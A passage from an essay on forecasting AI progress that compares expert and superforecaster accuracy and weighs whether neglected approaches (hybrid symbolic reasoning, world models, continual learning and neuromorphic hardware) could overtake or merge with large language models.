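The most careful test began in 2022 with a forecasting tournament of 169 people. Some were specialists in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

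| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the results gives a likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule of about 65 in favor of the specialists understanding AI better. That overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes depended on AI improving quickly, so the evidence from each overlaps. Taking the square root to allow for this gives about 8, which is still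 a good reason to prefer the specialists on this subject.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts don't always expect too little, so forecasters can't assume that raising experts' estimates will make them more accurate.

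Large surveys of AI researchers have been further off. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on a par with the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). The announcement came about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI, but had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

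Researchers' long-range forecasts have also changed a great deal in a short time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey from October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers had learned from new evidence or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 survey's date fits that habit because it was 24 years away, but the 2022 survey's date was 38 years away, so at least some of the change was probably a response to what AI had begun to do.

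Forecasts for a single year have been much closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions by 421 volunteers for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches a human expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
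| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers were not a sample of expert opinion. Most had heard about the survey from an AI newsletter or its social media posts, and half expected machines to do every job better than people by 2030. They did well on benchmarks, where they could extend a recent trend, and worse on revenue and public opinion.

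At first, people who expected extremely fast progress erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario. That finding relies on an outside estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, which has a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

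### Whether to defer to the experts

Forecasters have good reason to defer to the expert consensus. In the 2022 tournament, the average member of the educated public did about as well as the bottom 3% of the specialists and superforecasters. The median of the participants' forecasts was much better than relying on one participant, so a person who rejects the consensus needs to be much better than a typical expert to come out ahead, and few can show that they are. The list of ten approaches also supports deferring, since experts who ignored logic programming and Lisp machines lost nothing by it.

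However, neither the individual forecasters nor the pooled median of all 169 beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which were about things that change slowly. Todd made a related mistake in extending a trend. On the curves that AI benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects two more points each year will make forecasts that are far too low.

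Experts also tend to be wrong together. If a thousand researchers read the same papers and attend the same conferences, their judgements are not independent. The wording of survey questions can also change their answers. A median hides disagreement and the reasons for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a difficult programming test by 2030.

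Nearly all of these recent questions were about how fast the leading approach would improve, and none were about whether a dismissed one would return. Skill at forecasting the first may not carry over to the second. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes a similar gap, noting that people with excellent records on AI's technical progress have done much worse on its politics and economics. Experts have underestimated neural networks since 2022, which if anything makes a comeback by today's unpopular approaches less likely, because any rival would have to outperform stronger systems than experts expected.

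The 5% base rate describes approaches that experts had dismissed, so a forecaster who starts from it should not lower it again just because experts dismiss the approach. How they reached that opinion can still change the estimate. Suppose independent specialists recently tested the approach on modern hardware and it failed. If this happens to 60% of the dismissed approaches that will never succeed and 20% of those that will, the likelihood ratio is one-third and the probability falls from 5% to under 2%. If the critics have never tried the approach, or last tried it on much slower machines, their confidence adds almost no evidence and the estimate should stay near 5%. In 2011, a forecaster using this rule would have given more weight to the speech researchers' opinion than to the vision researchers'.

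## Approaches out of favour in 2026

To apply these checks today, a forecaster first has to identify which approaches AI researchers have dismissed. In 1998 researchers generally doubted neural networks and worked on other approaches, but in 2026 their opinions and their work no longer match. Many academics doubt the dominant approach, even though it receives most of the money and is the subject of a growing share of papers.

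### What researchers say and what they work on

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches, with more data, bigger networks and more compute, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AAAI also asked how much of a system would have to be symbolic for it to reason as well as a person, and 61.8% answered at least half, which suggests that symbolic AI is not a dismissed approach.

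The 61.8% probably overstates its support. Respondents could skip whole topics, and only just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the figure represents about 160 people, or a third of the sample. Of those who answered, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research. Two-thirds of the whole sample worked mainly at universities and only 19% in company research. The report itself describes formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI.

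Some press coverage changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the 76% doubted scaling up large language models, which are neural networks that learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. But Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* describes the question as one about current AI approaches in general. Someone who expects robots trained on video to succeed where chatbots fail might answer the two versions differently.

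Published research gives much less evidence of doubt. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year dealt with language models before 2023, but 3,720 did in 2025, or 19% of that year's total. Only 40 papers in 2025, or 0.2%, had "world model" as a keyword.

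The heads of leading laboratories have also defended scaling in public. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, raising a budget from $100 million to $1 billion brings the same gain as raising it from $10 million to $100 million. A sceptic could accept this relationship but doubt that anyone can afford such increases for long.

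Investors mostly back the dominant approach, but its rivals also attract funding. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The Deep View lists rounds of $900 million, $320 million and $315 million for three other world-model companies. These sums total about $2.6 billion, while Live Science puts venture capital for generative AI at $56 billion in 2024 alone.

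### Peer review and the narrowing of research

One study of peer review offers weak evidence that reviewers are prejudiced against symbolic AI. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2019), in *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, examined 12,364 papers. Words such as "neural" and "gradient" were associated with acceptance, while "logic", "rule", "fuzzy" and "knowledge" were associated with rejection. About 95% of the papers came from three sections of an online preprint archive and dated from 2007 to 2017. The rest came from the ICLR 2017, ACL 2017 and CoNLL 2016 conferences. The data therefore end several years before ChatGPT was released.

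Nobody had the reviewers' decisions on the preprints, so a preprint counted as accepted if it matched a paper published at a leading conference, and otherwise as probably rejected. A fuzzy logic paper published in a journal could therefore be counted as probably rejected. This may have happened often. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that journal articles emphasise fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers are more likely to cover robotics and deep learning.

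Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière had real acceptance decisions only for the 427 papers from ICLR. A model that used the words in each of those papers predicted acceptance roughly as well as guessing. ICLR is also a poor test because it is a deep learning conference and probably received few papers on logic. They say they cannot infer bias, since reviewers may simply prefer whatever gets the best benchmark scores. Their study is decent evidence of what conferences were publishing by 2017, but not of the reasons for those choices.

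There is better evidence that AI research has narrowed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the variety of topics had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than purely academic work. They describe a feedback loop in which graphics processors made deep learning practical, and its success attracted investment that paid for more data and chips suited to deep learning. The trend seems to have continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that physics and mathematics papers are as varied as they were before 2022, but that computer science is converging on deep learning and generative AI.

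When few people try an alternative approach, its lack of results is weaker evidence against it. Neural networks, for example, progressed slowly before 1990 partly because researchers had trained them with so little compute. Researchers may still have been right to concentrate on what works.

The best-known alternatives in 2026 are therefore more neglected than dismissed. They are closer to where neural networks stood in 1988, when experts disagreed, than in 1998. This is a reason for forecasters to start somewhat above the 5% used for dismissed approaches.

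### Symbolic and hybrid reasoning

Few people now propose to build intelligent machines from hand-written rules alone. Most advocates of symbolic methods want "neuro-symbolic" systems, in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic program reasons about them. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that large networks still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning, and that hybrids are the most promising way to combine such reasoning with pattern recognition. A symbolic program can show each step of its reasoning, and if its premises are true and its rules are sound, its conclusions must be true.

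The main difficulty is joining the neural network to the symbolic program. Jensen and colleagues report that nobody has found a general way to translate between a network's weights and the exact statements a symbolic program needs. "Neuro-symbolic" also covers many designs, so the success of one is weak evidence about the others.

The older obstacle was the labour of writing rules by hand, as people did for Cyc. Language models can now turn ordinary text into formal statements, though with some mistakes, so the material that symbolic AI lacked has become much easier to produce. Like the cheque readers of the 1990s, symbolic programs have stayed in use. AAAI notes that engineers use them to verify chips, software and communications protocols, where a single mistake can be very expensive.

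### World models

A world model predicts how a program's actions will change its surroundings, so the program can try out plans before acting. The Chinese feature article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality.

LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI, is its most prominent advocate. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses each scene into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next scene instead of every pixel. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

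A 2024 study that 蒋 describes supports his doubts about text. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour, apparently because it had no usable map of the city. The result shows that good predictions do not guarantee a good internal map, though a larger model with more varied training might not fail in the same way.

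Critics question both the term "world model" and the plan to build one. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the term has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, and that nobody knows which parts of the world such a model has to represent. AAAI's chapter on robots argues that an agent that only watches video does not learn how to act, which is a problem for LeCun's comparison with a child. If so, the scarce data are records of actions and their consequences, which are much harder to collect than video.

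*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports the strongest recent result, from a JEPA trained to control robots and simulated machines. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, or almost seven times fewer failures, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. But the new system still failed more than half of the many-step tasks, and these comparisons were only with other JEPAs. When it learned by imitating demonstrations, it was only "competitive" with established methods. These gains come from a better design at one point in time, so they don't show how quickly errors would fall with ten times the data.

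Large companies have taken an interest too. Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude?*, reports that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released a world model within two weeks in April. These releases count as uptake by outsiders only for world models in the broad sense. Some companies build models that generate whole pictures or scenes, the method LeCun wants to avoid, so their success could count against his approach.

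The commercial prospects of world models are hard to judge. Fortune (2026) found their near-term uses less obvious than those of AI coding tools, although companies are trying them in video games and weather forecasting. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that the start-ups reveal so little that even some of their partners and suppliers do not know exactly what the companies are building. The start-ups may be hiding good ideas from competitors, but forecasters cannot count secret products as evidence.

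### Learning from continuing experience

Companies usually train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants machines to keep learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do. According to The Decoder, AAAI's panel identified the inability to learn continuously as one of the shortcomings of current systems.

TD-Gammon illustrates the appeal of this approach, because it created its own training examples and was not limited to what human players knew. AAAI adds that an agent can test its beliefs about cause and effect by acting, while one that only reads has to rely on correlations.

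Most real-world tasks are harder to learn by trial and error than backgammon. Jensen and colleagues point out that robots need many trials, can cause damage while exploring, and often lose skills when they move from a simulation to the real world. Safety tests also become less reliable if a system keeps changing after its release, so a company may have good reason to keep the weights fixed even if it knows how to let the system continue learning.

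This approach is held back by a lack of safe places to practise where success is easy to measure. Homes and hospitals don't provide them, but software and mathematics do, because a program can run code or check a proof millions of times at little cost. Forecasters should therefore expect the approach to advance much sooner in software and mathematics than in household robots or medicine.

### Brain-like hardware

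Neuromorphic chips imitate the structure of nerve tissue. Many keep memory and calculation in the same place and use "spiking" units, which send brief pulses only when something changes. According to Jensen and colleagues, such chips suit devices that must be small, light and low-power, and more of them are now on sale.

Jensen and colleagues also describe serious problems. Results can vary between machines and even between runs on the same machine. Few people work in the area, so it lacks standard methods and benchmarks. Newcomers have to learn some physics, neuroscience and electrical engineering as well as computer science.

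Progress in neuromorphic chips is hard to forecast because nobody can draw a learning curve without an agreed benchmark. Their advocates mostly promise lower power use, not greater intelligence, so the chips could succeed in millions of hearing aids and drones without changing how anyone builds the most capable systems. Slower progress in ordinary chips helps them a little, as it helped the specialised neural network chips that returned after failing in the 1990s, but those chips ran the networks that people were already using.

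### The four candidates compared

None of the arguments against these approaches rules out success the way the parity theorem did for perceptrons with one trained layer. The other checks distinguish the approaches better. The entries in the table are judgements, and the last row shows neural networks at the end of 2011 for comparison.

| Approach | Main argument against it | Scarce resource and its trend | Wins over rivals | Improves with scale? | Uptake by outsiders |
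|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reasoning | The two halves are hard to join | Formal rules and proofs, now much cheaper to write | In proof and verification | Unclear | Yes, as a tool |
| World models of LeCun's kind | Vague aims, and watching may not teach acting | Records of actions and their results, still expensive | Mostly over its own earlier versions | Not yet shown | Broad for world models, unclear for this kind |
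| Continuing experience | Trials are slow and risky | Safe places to practise, plentiful in software but not in robotics | Mostly in games | Yes in games, unclear elsewhere | Yes, but mainly during training |
| Brain-like hardware | Results vary between machines | Standard chips and tests, slowly improving | On power use, not on accuracy | Unclear | Small devices |
| Neural networks, 2011 | Might not scale to ordinary photographs | Compute and labelled pictures, both newly available | Speech, handwriting and traffic signs | Yes, with more layers | Speech teams at large companies |

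No current candidate looks like neural networks did in 2011, because none has beaten the dominant approach by wide margins on several unrelated tasks. World models are perhaps closest to where neural networks stood in 2006, in that their promising results come from people who already believed in the approach. Hybrid reasoning and learning from experience have had more success, but much of it in combination with large neural networks.

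### Whether large language models are a dead end

Many experts believed in 2025 that large language models could not take AI much further. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) argued more broadly that deep neural networks were poor candidates for AGI. Such claims are easier to judge if we separate the different things people meant by them.

The boldest version was the false claim that language models could only repeat patterns from their training and would fail at new, difficult reasoning. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, four months after AAAI published its report. Kahn reported that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems.

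Another version is that errors accumulate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) repeats LeCun's argument that a model which produces its answer one piece at a time becomes exponentially less reliable as the answer gets longer. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of getting every step right is

0.99^*n*

where *n* is the number of steps. That is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

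The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to a model that writes straight through without checking its work. If the model catches and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.01%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 90%. By late 2026, companies were building systems that ran tests, checked their answers and tried again. The argument did not cover these systems, just as the theorems about perceptrons did not cover the more complex networks that people built later.

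| Version of the claim | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models cannot do new, difficult reasoning | False |
| Accumulating errors rule out long tasks | False for systems that check their work |
| Learning to predict text is not enough by itself | Plausible, but the leading systems no longer rely on it alone |
| Language models will not master the physical world | Open |
| Systems built around language models will never match people at everything | Open, and hard to settle without a definition |

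The third version has survived partly because it has become less relevant. Companies now also train their models with rewards and let them use tools, so few people depend on the outcome of an experiment with text alone. Sceptics can say these extra methods prove them right, while supporters can treat them as part of building a language model. AAAI never specified how much a method could change and still count as a "current approach", so its question does not settle who is right.

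The fourth version matters most for world models. The taxi study and the difficulty of long robot tasks give it some support, but critics of neural networks made similar claims about chairs and ordinary photographs in the 1990s. A forecaster should ask for a particular task and a date before giving it much weight.

### When the dominant approach absorbs a rival

Neural networks displaced SVMs in image recognition and older statistical models of sound in speech recognition. But most dismissed ideas that return do so by becoming part of the dominant approach, as three of the ten counted earlier did.

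Reinforcement learning shows most clearly how a forecaster who tracks an approach's share of papers can miss its growing importance inside the leading systems. After training a language model to predict text, companies use reinforcement learning to reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Khanbayov and Kurban found 138 papers on reinforcement learning at the five conferences in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so its share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

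Formal proof checking returned in a similar way. A proof checker is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to suggest steps and a checker called Lean to verify them. Together with another DeepMind program, it reached silver-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The checker made training easier because it could recognise a correct proof without human help. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language. A symbolic component can therefore be useful without being necessary, and its role can grow or shrink.

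World models might follow the same path. A language model could use a world model to predict the results of several plans for a household task, then choose the best plan. LeCun could fairly call this a success for his idea, and OpenAI could as fairly call it a better chatbot. People who had bet on whether world models would "win" would then have no agreed way to settle the bet.

### Wording a question that someone can score

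A usable question has to say what counts as the approach, which systems matter and how important the approach has to be. "Will world models replace language models by 2032?" does none of these. A better version would be:

What part will learned world models play in at least three of the five AI systems that rank highest on 31 December 2031 on a named public index covering both office work and robot tasks?

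The forecaster gives each outcome a probability, and the four probabilities add up to 100%.

| Outcome | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Replacement | The system plans with a world model and keeps at least 90% of its score without any language model |
| Essential part | It has both, needs the language model, and loses at least 10% of its score without the world model |
| Minor part | It has both, needs the language model, and loses less than 10% without the world model |
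| Neither | No outcome above applies to three of the five systems |

The question also needs to define "world model", because some researchers believe that language models already contain one in their weights. The definition could, for example, count only a separate component trained to predict the next state from the present state and a proposed action. The index has to include robot tasks, or it might miss the systems in which world models are most useful.

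Companies often keep their designs secret, so the question should name three judges. If the developers have not published the necessary tests, the judges will decide from public evidence. The percentages are arbitrary, but everyone should agree on them before the result is known.

If the outcomes are listed separately, a forecaster can without contradiction assign a 5% probability to replacement and 35% to the approach becoming an essential part of the final system. Someone who believes that LeCun is right about the idea but wrong about its place in that system can then express this view as a forecast that others can check later.

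### Events that should change the forecast

Forecasters should also decide beforehand which events would change their minds. New funding, famous recruits and crowded conferences should carry little weight, since they preceded the disappointments with expert systems and with neural networks after 1988. The Institute for Security and Technology's *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026) describes signals of this kind, with billions of dollars and a growing share of top talent going into world models.

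Paper counts are slightly more useful. Khanbayov and Kurban flagged topics that were new, growing quickly, present at several conferences and still fairly small. Of the 71 topics their rule flagged for 2022, 19 (27%) had at least tripled their number of papers by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. The rule flagged 63% of the topics that tripled and 27% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. World models met all four conditions in 2025.

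That ratio is probably too generous. The conferences grew 2.3-fold over the same years, so a topic could triple with only a modest rise in its share. Two of the five cases that suggested the rule, language models and a method for drawing three-dimensional scenes, also surged in the years used to test it. Most importantly for forecasting revivals, the rule applies only to topics that became noticeable within the past three years, so it would have excluded neural networks in 2011.

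Results from experiments should count for more. These events would justify a substantial change:

- **World models:** a JEPA clearly beats other kinds of robot controller on two unrelated shared tests, and a group with no ties to LeCun repeats the result. A published curve in which failures keep falling with more data would strengthen the case. If controllers built on language models matched it with the same data, the forecast should fall.
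- **Hybrid reasoning:** developers remove the symbolic part from a leading system and its score drops sharply on several kinds of task. If the network alone keeps catching up, as it did in Olympiad mathematics, the forecast for an essential role should fall.
- **Continuing experience:** a system keeps improving for months after its release by learning from its own work, without forgetting older skills or failing its safety tests.
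- **Brain-like hardware:** a neuromorphic machine runs a leading model as accurately as ordinary chips for a small fraction of the energy, and an independent laboratory confirms it.
- **Language models:** two successive generations use about ten times more compute than the last and hardly improve on new tests that still leave plenty of room. That would raise the chances of every rival, because researchers would have a reason to look elsewhere.
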